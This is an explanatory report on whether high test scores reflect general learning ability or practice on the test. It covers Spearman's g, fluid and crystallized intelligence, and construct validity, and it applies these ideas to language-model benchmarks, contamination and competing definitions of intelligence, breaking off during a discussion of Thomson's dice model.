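# General Learning Ability and Trained Test Performance: Can They Be Told Apart?

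## Two explanations of a high test score

General learning ability is the capacity to learn new skills and reason through many kinds of problems. Trained test performance is skill at one kind of test, gained by practicing that kind of test. Either can produce a high score. Psychologists have tried to tell them apart since the early twentieth century, because the schools and employers who use mental tests mostly want to predict how someone will do outside the test. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) face the same difficulty, and the systems they study have usually trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

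Suppose two applicants take the same reasoning test and get the same mark. One has never seen a test like it and works out each problem on the spot. The other has spent months on practice papers and recognises most of the problems by type. The difference is irrelevant if the only aim is to rank people on that test, but it matters a good deal to an employer who wants to know which of them will cope better with work that neither has done before.

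*Human Cognitive Architecture as an Intelligent Natural Information Processing System* makes nearly the same distinction between general intelligence, which appears in novel problems across many domains, and expertise, which is high performance on familiar tasks in one domain after long experience. Psychologists and AI researchers also define intelligence in several other ways, but the two applicants pose a problem under any of these definitions.

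### The two parts of a score

The usual formulation of the problem comes from the British psychologist Charles Spearman. For *General Intelligence* (1904), he collected school marks, ratings of children's cleverness and common sense, and results from simple sensory tasks such as telling two nearly identical musical tones apart. He then calculated how strongly these measures correlated. (A correlation is 0 when two measures have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step.) In one school, marks in classics correlated 0.83 with marks in French and 0.63 with musical talent. Even the weakest correlation, between musical talent and tone discrimination, was 0.40.

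Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share one function, or one group of functions, and that the rest of each activity is specific to it. This division of a score into two parts has lasted. After correcting for measurement error, he put the correlation with the common function at 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.70 for music. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between children that the common function accounts for, which for music is 0.49, or about half. The samples were tiny (one series covered 24 village children, and the chief result of another came from 22 pupils), so the 0.99 figure deserves little trust.

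Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, wrote the division as an equation in which a person's result on a test equals a weight times *g*, the general factor, plus another weight times *s*, the specific factor. A person's *g* is the same on every test, while *s* changes from test to test. He noted that this defines *g* only as whatever the tests have in common and leaves its nature open. He compared this to betting on a playing card after seeing only its back. Psychologists still dispute whether *g* reflects a single capacity or many small overlapping ones.

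The weight on *g* is the test's g-loading, which is its correlation with *g* on a scale from 0 to 1. The *s* part is specific ability, which is skill at that test or narrow type of test that other tests do not share. Practice is only one source of it. In 1904, Spearman wrote that the extra link between two Latin marks must come partly from natural talent and partly from favourable circumstances, and that circumstances might often matter more.

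A person's *g* is also their position relative to other people in a group, and Spearman's method works only if the members of that group differ.

### One score and two unknowns

Take a test with a g-loading of 0.8, which is high but within the normal range for reasoning tests. The equation for a score *x* is then

x = 0.8g + 0.6s

Every quantity here is measured in standard deviations from the group average, so 0 is average and 1 is higher than about 84% of the group. In the group as a whole, *g* and *s* are uncorrelated, and the squared weights add up to 1 (0.64 + 0.36). So *g* accounts for 64% of the variation in scores, and *s*, which for simplicity includes chance error as well as everything specific to the test, accounts for the other 36%.

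Person A has high general ability (g = 1.5) and no special skill at the test (s = 0). Person B has average general ability but has trained hard, which has raised B's specific ability to s = 2.

- A: 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

A and B both scored higher than about 88% of the group. Infinitely many other combinations of *g* and *s* also give 1.2, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart because it gives one equation for two unknowns. An examiner who knows nothing about anyone's practice can still make a best guess from how the two parts usually combine, which for a score of 1.2 is *g* = 0.96 and *s* = 0.72. That value of *g* is too low for A and much too high for B.

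A and B now take a second test with the same g-loading, of a kind neither has practised. Its specific part is a new *s*, which, without other information, has an expected value of zero for both. A's expected score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and B's is 0.

These are averages, and a single new test can mislead because A may happen to be bad at it or B may have a knack for it. If the specific parts follow a normal distribution, B would outscore A on one new test about 8% of the time. On the average of four new tests with unrelated specific parts, B would come out ahead only about once in 400 comparisons, so several tests can separate A from B when one cannot. Spearman described the same effect when he defended throwing very mixed tests into one "hotchpot", a habit he admitted seemed unscientific. The specific parts largely cancel, leaving roughly a measure of *g*.

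The cancelling works only if the tests draw on different specific skills. Spearman found that crossing out every letter *a* on a page and crossing out every letter *e* drew on much the same specific skill. Latin grammar and Latin translation also overlapped, and he noticed that some of the children did better at both because they had been learning Latin for longer. Treating those two marks as independent evidence of general ability would therefore count the effect of the extra lessons twice.

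Psychologists call this kind of spillover "transfer". Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to the one a person trained on, and far transfer is improvement on very different ones. If half of B's trained advantage carried over to a similar second test, B's new *s* would be 1 and the expected score would rise from 0 to 0.6, with no change in B's general ability. An examiner who chooses tests that are too similar can therefore mistake near transfer for *g*.

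The equation allows practice to raise *g* itself. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, explained that such a gain should raise scores on every mental test in proportion to the test's g-loading. If months of study had raised B's *g* by 0.5, B's score should rise by 0.4 on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by 0.2 on a test with a loading of 0.4, even if B had never studied for those tests. A gain in specific ability should raise scores only on the practised test and perhaps on closely similar ones. In 1927 Spearman, whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, thought the most reasonable conclusion for the time being was that education mostly shapes *s* and normally has little influence on *g*.

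### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Ability can also be divided by how much a task depends on what a person has already learned. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge, while crystallized intelligence draws on learned knowledge and procedures. *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* describes fluid intelligence as how efficiently a person processes new information and crystallized intelligence as what the person already knows.

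The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the terms in 1943. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, used archived letters to show that much of the idea came from Donald Hebb, a Canadian psychologist who had been testing patients after brain surgery. One patient, a 30-year-old known as R.M., had lost part of his right temporal lobe eight years earlier. He scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on tests that did not use language, and he failed one of those completely. Most people would have concluded from his conversation and his score on the standard intelligence test of the day that nothing was wrong. Hebb came to think that a person may need much more intellectual power to find a better way of doing something than to keep doing it that way.

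That describes person B fairly well. It also explains why Cattell thought a single score meant different things at different ages. In his account, fluid ability rises until adolescence and then slowly declines. Children's scores therefore depend mainly on fluid ability, while adults' best performances come from habits of judgement they formed long before.

Current models of intelligence put fluid and crystallized ability side by side beneath *g*, as *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* describes, so the distinction between them is not the same as the one between *g* and specific ability. Vocabulary tests cover only learned knowledge, yet they usually have high g-loadings. One common explanation is that people use fluid ability to learn, so those who learn quickly end up knowing more words. On that view, a test of knowledge is a record of past learning, and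 a good one if everyone had similar chances to learn. B's months of practice papers gave B a chance that A did not have, so the test is not a good record for comparing them.

Cattell and two colleagues had tried to list everything that can move an intelligence-test score. Brown reproduces their formula:

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

*P* is performance on the test, *G* is inherited general ability, and *dG* is what the environment has added to it. *c* is how close the person's culture is to the culture of the test, and *t* is familiarity with tests and training in taking them. *f* covers fatigue and similar fluctuations in the ability itself, *fv* covers changes in effort and interest, *e* is chance error, and *K* covers special abilities. A's advantage belongs in *G* and *dG*, and most of B's belongs in *t* and *K*. The formula is more realistic than a two-part equation but harder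 to use, because each score depends on eight unknowns.

### Construct validity

General ability cannot be measured directly, so there is no known value to check a test against. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, meaning something they postulate to explain how people perform. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct it is supposed to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that the case for a test has to rest on many connected predictions about which other measures it should and should not correlate with, which groups should differ on it, and what should happen to scores after an intervention.

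Coaching is one of their interventions, and they took their argument about it from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. Suppose coaching raises a pupil's score on an intelligence test. If the pupil's intellectual work at school also improves, the score should have risen, and the test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning. If the pupil gets better at taking the test but no better at school, the test has poor validity for that purpose.

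Cronbach and Meehl also wanted investigators to estimate how valid a test is rather than ask whether it is valid. Their example is a test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If scores correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If scores also correlate 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity. These two correlations can therefore only place the share that reflects creativity between 36% and 84%.

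AI researchers have borrowed this vocabulary. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability such as mathematical reasoning as a construct, because it cannot be measured directly the way height can. By Spearman's reasoning, if several mathematics tests all reflect that capability, AI systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these tests should correlate less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

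### How a language model gets its score

A language model is a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right fragment more likely. The texts include much of the public internet, books and computer code. A model that predicts them well has learned grammar, facts and a good deal about how people solve problems, since the texts include worked solutions.

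Developers then train the model further, using methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. This suits mathematics and programming especially well, because a computer can check the answers and the model can practise on a huge number of problems. A developer can give a model the equivalent of B's months of practice papers in a short time and on a much larger scale.

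Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The score measures performance on the task, but people usually use it to make claims about the phenomenon. Construct validity concerns whether that inference is sound. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence that it was.

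Some of the gaps they describe could also be called specific abilities. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required answers in a particular format. Following the format can be difficult in itself, so a model that has learned it gains marks without reasoning any better. Their example of narrow sampling is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may be a poor guide to how it handles harder arithmetic.

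A more basic problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's own questions or answers. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because people post and discuss benchmarks online, and those pages end up in pretraining data. Reusing items makes contamination more likely, and 42.6% of the benchmarks in the review took items from earlier benchmarks. Contamination differs from training on the test task, in which the developer trains the model on material of the same type as the benchmark without using its actual questions.

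Training can therefore give a model at least three things that raise its benchmark score: stored answers, skill at a type of task, and a wider ability to learn. For example, a benchmark question might be how many apples a shopkeeper has left after starting with 48, selling a quarter of them, and then selling 10 more. A model with a stored answer gives 26 because it has seen this question before, and it may still give 26 when an examiner changes 48 to 60. A model with skill at the task type gets 35 for the new version and can solve thousands of similar problems. But it may fail if the examiner invents a way of writing numbers, explains it in a paragraph with a few examples, and writes the problem in that notation. A model with a wider ability to learn can use the explanation to solve the problem.

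That last kind of learning can happen without changing the parameters. The model works from the instructions and examples it is given, somewhat as a person follows the rules of an unfamiliar game. Training produced this ability, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model's score comes from training or from ability. It is more useful to ask how broadly the model can apply what it learned in training.

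Stored answers and skill at a task type both correspond loosely to *s* in Spearman's equation, though stored answers are much narrower. A wider ability to learn is the closest match to *g*, but human *g* is a statistic about differences between people, and a factor that describes people need not describe a set of computer programs. The comparison with person B also has a limit, because it relied on a second test that B had not practised. Such tests are fairly easy to find for people, but an examiner may struggle to be sure that any published type of problem is new to a model that has read much of the internet.

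People and models also differ in whether they can be tested before any practice. A psychologist could have tested B before and after the practice papers, but a language model produces gibberish before training, so it has no unpractised score to compare with. Unlike psychologists, AI developers can search the training data for a benchmark's questions, and can make identical copies of a model and give each copy different practice.

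## Definitions based on learning efficiency and novelty

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by defining "intelligence" so that skill gained by practising the test does not count. Others prefer a definition under which how a skill was acquired does not matter. Person B, after months of practice papers, and a heavily trained language model both look intelligent under some of these definitions and merely well prepared under others.

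### Performance across all environments

The broadest definition comes from *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). After surveying definitions by psychologists and computer scientists, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. Chess is an environment in this sense, and so is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.

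They then turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the intelligence of the agent π. V is π's expected total reward in the environment μ, and is at most 1. The sum includes every environment that has this limit on total reward and that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

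There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

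A narrow specialist gets a very low score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a high reward in chess and almost none elsewhere, and chess has a small weight because it is complex. Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

But the formula includes only the agent's rewards, not how the agent came to earn them. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table. Legg and Hutter answered that they did not care whether an agent used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it worked in a wide range of environments.

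Fast learning raises an agent's score, because a slow learner misses rewards in the meantime, but knowing the answer beforehand raises it even more. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 2^(−k) in round *k* whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent built to change its action every round collects at least 0.5 in total. An agent that repeats a single action for ten rounds before working out the pattern collects at most 0.001. Legg and Hutter wrote elsewhere in the paper that solving a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, but their formula does not separate the two.

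No program can calculate K exactly, so nobody can calculate Υ either. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

### Skill per unit of knowledge and experience

Deep Blue showed that a program can play chess well without the whole range of human reasoning, which many people in the 1970s had thought necessary. Its makers learned little about intelligence from building it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) concluded that skill at a known task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into a program or by giving the program more training data. A program that stores enough game positions, each with a good move, can play any video game well by copying the move from the most similar position. Chollet's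 real-world example was OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, less accomplished players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of what it knew at the start, what experience it received and how far it had to generalise. He separated the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. For a game-playing AI, the training procedure is part of the learning system, and the finished network is the skill program. He did not consider the finished program intelligent, and compared it to paper on which someone has written a proof.

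With its subscripts trimmed, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- The tasks are those in the system's scope, meaning tasks that it can learn and that the examiner values.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task. Skill is a skill program's average result over all possible test runs.
- ω is the value the examiner puts on reaching that level.
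- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback that the system meets in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that lead to success, so a system that succeeds half the time loses half its score.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already holds before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives in training, as a multiple of the information in the solution.
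- GD stands for generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the starting system with the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

Chollet measured information by program length. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and describing it given the starting system still takes 800 bits, P is 0.2. Information about other tasks does not count, so knowing irrelevant facts barely raises P.

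He illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In training, a system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The test contains −0.1, whose correct label is "true". The short rule fails, while a longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. If the shortest rule had also worked on the test, generalization difficulty would have been zero, and so would the score for that task.

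Suppose two systems learn to sort photographs and both reach 90% accuracy, one after 100 examples and the other after a million. The numbers below are invented, for a case in which the solution is 1,000 bits long, both systems start with 200 of those bits and always succeed, and ω is 1.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Skill (θ) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
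| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.45 | 0.055 |

The fast learner takes in 8 useful bits from each example, for a total of 800 bits and E = 0.8. The slow learner's examples provide an average of only 0.008 useful bits each, but the total is 8,000 bits. The total can exceed the length of the solution because the system keeps missing information, which the formula counts again each time an example provides it. Each score is 0.9 × 0.5 divided by P + E.

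The slow learner used 10,000 times as many examples, but its score is only about eight times lower, because Chollet measures experience by the new, useful information in the examples rather than by their number. If the slow learner had learned everything useful from its first 100 photographs and the rest had only repeated it, the two systems would have had the same score. However, a million photographs probably cover more of the cases in the test than 100 do, which would reduce the slow learner's GD and lower its score further.

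Block's look-up table does badly under this definition. It holds the solution from the start, so GD is zero however well it performs.

Like Υ, this formula depends on shortest programs that nobody can calculate. Chollet offered it as a guide, not as the only correct definition. In practice, he advised comparing only systems that can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests around these conditions.

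He also rejected Legg and Hutter's aim of covering every possible environment. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but much worse at finding the longest one. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, but struggle in three and fail in four. He took this as evidence that human intelligence is specialised, and argued that AI tests should use tasks that matter to people.

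In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker reasonably doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but finds it hard to deny that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence.

### Intelligence, achievement and expertise

Psychologists have usually been less interested in how efficiently a person learns a skill than in whether the problem is new to the person. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perception and thought. They define artificial intelligence as an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using computational algorithms. "Maximal" refers to what someone can do with full effort. This differs from what people usually do, since test scores correlate only about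 0.45 with how much intellectual activity people typically seek out.

For measurement, they replace "goal" with a standardised task that has objectively correct answers. Test-takers should have had no exposure to the task and ideally should not know what type of question to expect.

They use other words for performance on familiar tasks. Achievement is how far someone has developed their potential in a particular field through teaching or practice. An American bar examination, which law graduates must pass to practise law, measures achievement because candidates study for it. Expertise is exceptionally high performance after long practice. One of their examples is a pair of students who trained themselves to repeat sequences of 68 and 82 digits, when most adults can repeat about seven.

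By these standards, person B has shown achievement, and so has an AI system whose developers trained it on the kind of puzzle in the test. In April 2024, Gignac and Szodorai judged that the evidence for AI systems pointed to achievement, and perhaps expertise, more than to intelligence. Their judgment covers only the systems of that time, but the distinction between achievement and intelligence applies to any model.

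They object that Legg and Hutter do not require goals to be novel, specify maximal capacity, or describe the processes that produce intelligent behaviour. The lack of a novelty requirement is the serious omission, because it allows Block's table to count as intelligent. A definition of ability does not obviously need to describe the processes that produce it.

Their main objection to Chollet is that learning is only one part of intelligence. A widely used model of human abilities includes learning efficiency as one of 17 broad abilities. Another is processing speed, which psychologists can measure with tests that require almost no learning. In an inspection-time test, two lines flash on a screen and the person says which is longer. A typical healthy adult needs to see the lines for about 45 milliseconds, and people who need less time tend to do better on complex mental tests (the correlation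 is about −0.50).

Part of this disagreement is about words. In the psychologists' model, learning efficiency means how easily someone stores new information in long-term memory, such as the names that go with a set of faces. Chollet's skill acquisition is a much broader concept that explicitly includes memory and fluid intelligence. The point about speed is harder to answer, because his formula gives the same score to a system that learns a task in a second and one that needs a year, provided they use the same information. He listed time and computing power as possible additions but left them out.

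Gignac and Szodorai's definition requires the task to be new, so vocabulary tests fit it poorly despite their high g-loadings. Yet they explain objective scoring with a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", which only someone who has already learned the word can answer with confidence.

### Views without a sharp boundary

Other psychologists never accepted that intelligence and acquired skill are different kinds of thing. In 1984 Lloyd Humphreys, quoted by Gignac and Szodorai, defined intelligence as a person's entire repertoire of acquired skills, knowledge, learned approaches to problems and tendencies to generalise, as far as people consider these intellectual. On this view, general and trained ability differ only in breadth. B's practice papers raised B's intelligence, but only slightly, because they added one small skill to a very large repertoire. The test is misleading because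 it draws heavily on the part of the repertoire that B has just improved.

Gignac and Szodorai criticize such definitions for only listing the parts of intelligence. But Humphreys's list is useful in practice, because an examiner who follows it will sample widely, and a wide sample would reveal B's narrow preparation.

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist then at Yale, went further in the late 1990s. In an article published by the American Federation of Teachers, he described two boys with different IQ scores and proposed that they were simply at different stages in developing the expertise that the test measures. *Giftedness and Expertise* sets out the same view and defines developing expertise as the ongoing process of acquiring and consolidating the skills needed for mastery in some area of life. Conventional tests cover only a small part of that expertise. Sternberg gave a similar account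 of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, in *Metacognition, abilities, and developing expertise*.

This is a good reason not to treat an IQ score as a fixed quantity that underlies all learning, but it does not explain why two children with the same lessons and practice may still be at different stages. Chollet's definition is about that difference. Sternberg need not deny that it exists, and his own 2011 definition of intelligence begins with the capacity to learn from experience.

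Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence in AI systems and measure generality instead. They define it as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(M, t), with tasks t drawn from Q

Here f is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q describes how often each task comes up. The paper rejects the assumptions that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence and that a real inner quantity called intelligence produces the scores. Part of its evidence is that models that do better on ARC-AGI do not always do better on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. This shows that the two rankings are not interchangeable, but LMArena measures popularity, which a valid test of learning ability need not predict.

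They support the argument with a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and cannot find one that serves all three sports. However, the first engineer trained the robot for polo, so its success shows the value of training on more sports but not how the robot would cope with a fourth.

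Dhar and colleagues also point out that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore add a measure of how tightly a model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty, with a higher value for tighter clustering. This measure is not enough on its own, because a less capable model can score higher. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11.

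Their average is similar to Legg and Hutter's sum, but uses Q in place of the simplicity weights. Neither measure distinguishes memorising from problem solving, so a model that memorised every task in Q gets the same average as one that worked them all out.

### How to judge novelty

Readers of this report have almost certainly never added 37,482 to 91,650, but anyone who learned addition at school can do it by a familiar method. A definition that relies on novelty therefore has to specify whether the exact question, the type of question or the method of solving it must be new. Gignac and Szodorai require a new type of question, which excludes this sum. But even a new type of puzzle has familiar parts, such as shapes, rows and the idea of a pattern, and Gignac and Szodorai do not specify how many of these a puzzle can have and still count as new.

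Chollet treats novelty as a matter of degree. A program trained on photographs of cats faces a little novelty when shown an unfamiliar cat. A robot that has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen faces more, and a system given an entirely new kind of task faces more still. Generalization difficulty (GD) measures novelty on a scale from 0 to 1, but nobody can calculate it for a real task, so examiners have to rely on judgement.

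Chollet also concluded that a task should be new to both the system and its developers. For example, in the 1960s a programmer named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. The individual questions could be new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to solve that type of question. The same reasoning extends to language models, which learn from text by millions of people. If one of those people explained a method online, the model may be applying that person's solution even if its developers have never seen the problem.

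Legg and Hutter's definition does not require novelty, but a test based on it would. They suggested generating environments at random, which makes new items easy to produce. But developers who have the generator can also produce unlimited practice material, as Chollet warned about computer-generated game levels, and then only the exact test items are new.

Humphreys considers a new problem useful mainly because it samples a part of the repertoire that nobody has deliberately trained. In Sternberg's view, coping with unfamiliar problems could itself be a form of expertise, which some children have had more opportunity to develop. Dhar and colleagues leave novelty to whoever chooses Q. They want evaluations to add new tasks as they emerge, so that a model can't rely entirely on old answers, but their formula gives no extra credit for solving a new task.

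### How to count evolution and pretraining

A newborn child has had no lessons, but evolution has shaped its brain over a very long time. A pretrained language model also begins a test with a great deal already in place. If a child and a model both learn a new game from five examples, each may have drawn on more experience than those five examples provide.

Chollet counts the knowledge people are born with, but not the time evolution took to produce it. Following a theory in developmental psychology, he lists four kinds of inborn knowledge: that the world contains lasting objects, that some of them are agents with goals, that small quantities can be compared and added, and that space has a basic geometry. He argues that evolution could pass on only information that affected survival and stayed true for a very long time, so people should have little innate knowledge that other primates lack.

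The same rule would count only the relevant information in a pretrained model, however many words it was trained on, but that information can still change a ranking. Suppose the fast learner in the photograph example had been pretrained on millions of similar pictures, so that it started with 900 of the 1,000 bits and got the last 100 from its 100 examples. Then P is 0.9, E is 0.1, and GD cannot exceed 0.1 because only a tenth of the solution was missing. With a GD of 0.05, its score falls from 0.45 to 0.045, slightly below the slow learner's 0.055. An examiner who knew only the number of examples would have wrongly ranked the fast learner first.

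An examiner could also start the count before pretraining. The model would then have less starting knowledge and more experience. The experience might grow by far more than the knowledge shrinks, because the formula counts information again each time a slow learner misses it. GD would probably rise too, since the untrained system holds less of the solution. The same model's score can therefore depend on where the examiner decides its training begins.

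Chollet would exclude knowledge about the world from the comparison but not inborn strategies for learning, because he regards those strategies as intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is fuzzy even in people. In a language model, pretraining produces both the facts and the ability to learn from a few examples, and both are stored in the same parameters, so researchers cannot simply remove the facts and test what is left. Chollet's rule is that a system with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes should not take that test, and a model trained on much of the internet clearly has more than a newborn.

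The other definitions avoid this calculation in different ways. Legg and Hutter count every ability an agent has, whether it came from evolution, a programmer or training. They wondered whether people would score very high, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. Gignac and Szodorai consider only exposure to the task, so evolution and general reading would not disqualify anyone, but pretraining that included similar puzzles would. For Humphreys, pretraining would be another way to acquire a repertoire, much like schooling. For Dhar and colleagues, pretraining matters only through its effect on performance.

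The right starting point for measuring learning efficiency depends on the examiner's purpose. A company choosing between two finished models needs to know how well each will learn the company's own tasks, and can treat pretraining as part of the product it is buying. A researcher comparing two training methods has to count pretraining, because its data is part of the data each method needs.

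## Correlations between human tests and what they show about g

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, or Legg and Hutter's, for a real person, so psychologists have mostly studied general ability through correlations between tests. Their central finding, called the positive manifold, is that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. People with large vocabularies tend to do better than average at mental arithmetic and shape puzzles, although these tasks seem to have little in common. The correlations vary in size, but they appear in many populations and with many kinds of task, as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues note in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006).

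### How factor analysis finds g

Factor analysis extracts *g* from a table of correlations. Four school subjects from Spearman's data are enough to show how it works.

| | Classics | French | English | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |

Suppose that *g* is the only thing any two subjects have in common. Their specific parts are then unrelated, and the correlation between two subjects equals the product of their g-loadings. Writing *c*, *f* and *e* for the loadings of classics, French and English gives three equations:

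c × f = 0.83, c × e = 0.78, f × e = 0.67

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels *f* and *e* and leaves c² = 0.966, so *c* is 0.98. Then *f* is 0.84 and *e* is 0.79. The correlation of 0.63 between classics and music gives music a loading of 0.64. Spearman's own loadings were higher because he corrected for measurement error.

A single factor can almost always account for the correlations among three subjects, so testing the idea requires a fourth. For music, the loadings imply correlations of 0.54 with French and 0.51 with English, and Spearman observed 0.57 and 0.51. Mathematics fits less well. Its correlation of 0.70 with classics implies about 0.60 with French and 0.57 with English, but Spearman observed 0.67 and 0.64.

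Modern programs do the same with many tests at once, finding the loadings that best reproduce the whole table. They can then estimate a person's *g* by averaging their scores, giving more weight to tests with high loadings. One factor is rarely enough, because verbal tests correlate with each other more strongly than *g* alone would imply, and so do spatial tests. Psychologists therefore add group factors such as verbal and spatial ability and place *g* above them. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) write in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

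### What the positive manifold leaves open

Because of the positive manifold, a person's score on one test helps predict their scores on others. If two tests correlate at 0.6, people who score one standard deviation above average on one will average 0.6 standard deviations above average on the other. *g* also predicts school marks and job performance, and someone who wants only to predict these can use it without knowing why the tests correlate.

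The reason test scores correlate matters for understanding what practice does. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways to interpret a factor. It may be a real quantity that causes the scores, as temperature causes the readings of several cheap thermometers to rise and fall together. Or it may be like an economic index, which summarises many measures that tend to move together but does not cause any of them.

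Holding a match under one thermometer does not affect the others, while growth in one industry may well help its suppliers. Factor analysis can produce a single strong factor in both cases, so the correlations alone cannot show which comparison fits *g*.

### A single underlying ability

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists proposed that it reflects processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time), brain size or the efficiency of neurons. In each account, people differ in one quantity that affects their performance on every test, much as temperature affects every thermometer.

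This is the simplest explanation, and it easily explains correlations between very dissimilar tests. Its weakness is that, as of 2017, researchers still did not agree on what the quantity is after a century of study. Many candidates correlate with *g*, but none is generally accepted as its single cause. Even the American psychologist Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of *g*, described it only as a biologically based variable. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that he also argued in places that *g* may not correspond to any single process.

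### Thomson's bonds

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that similar correlations can arise without a general factor. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice instead of testing people. A boy's mark on each of ten imaginary tests was the total of a set of dice, and some dice counted towards several tests. No die counted towards more than five, so the ten tests had no factor common to them all.

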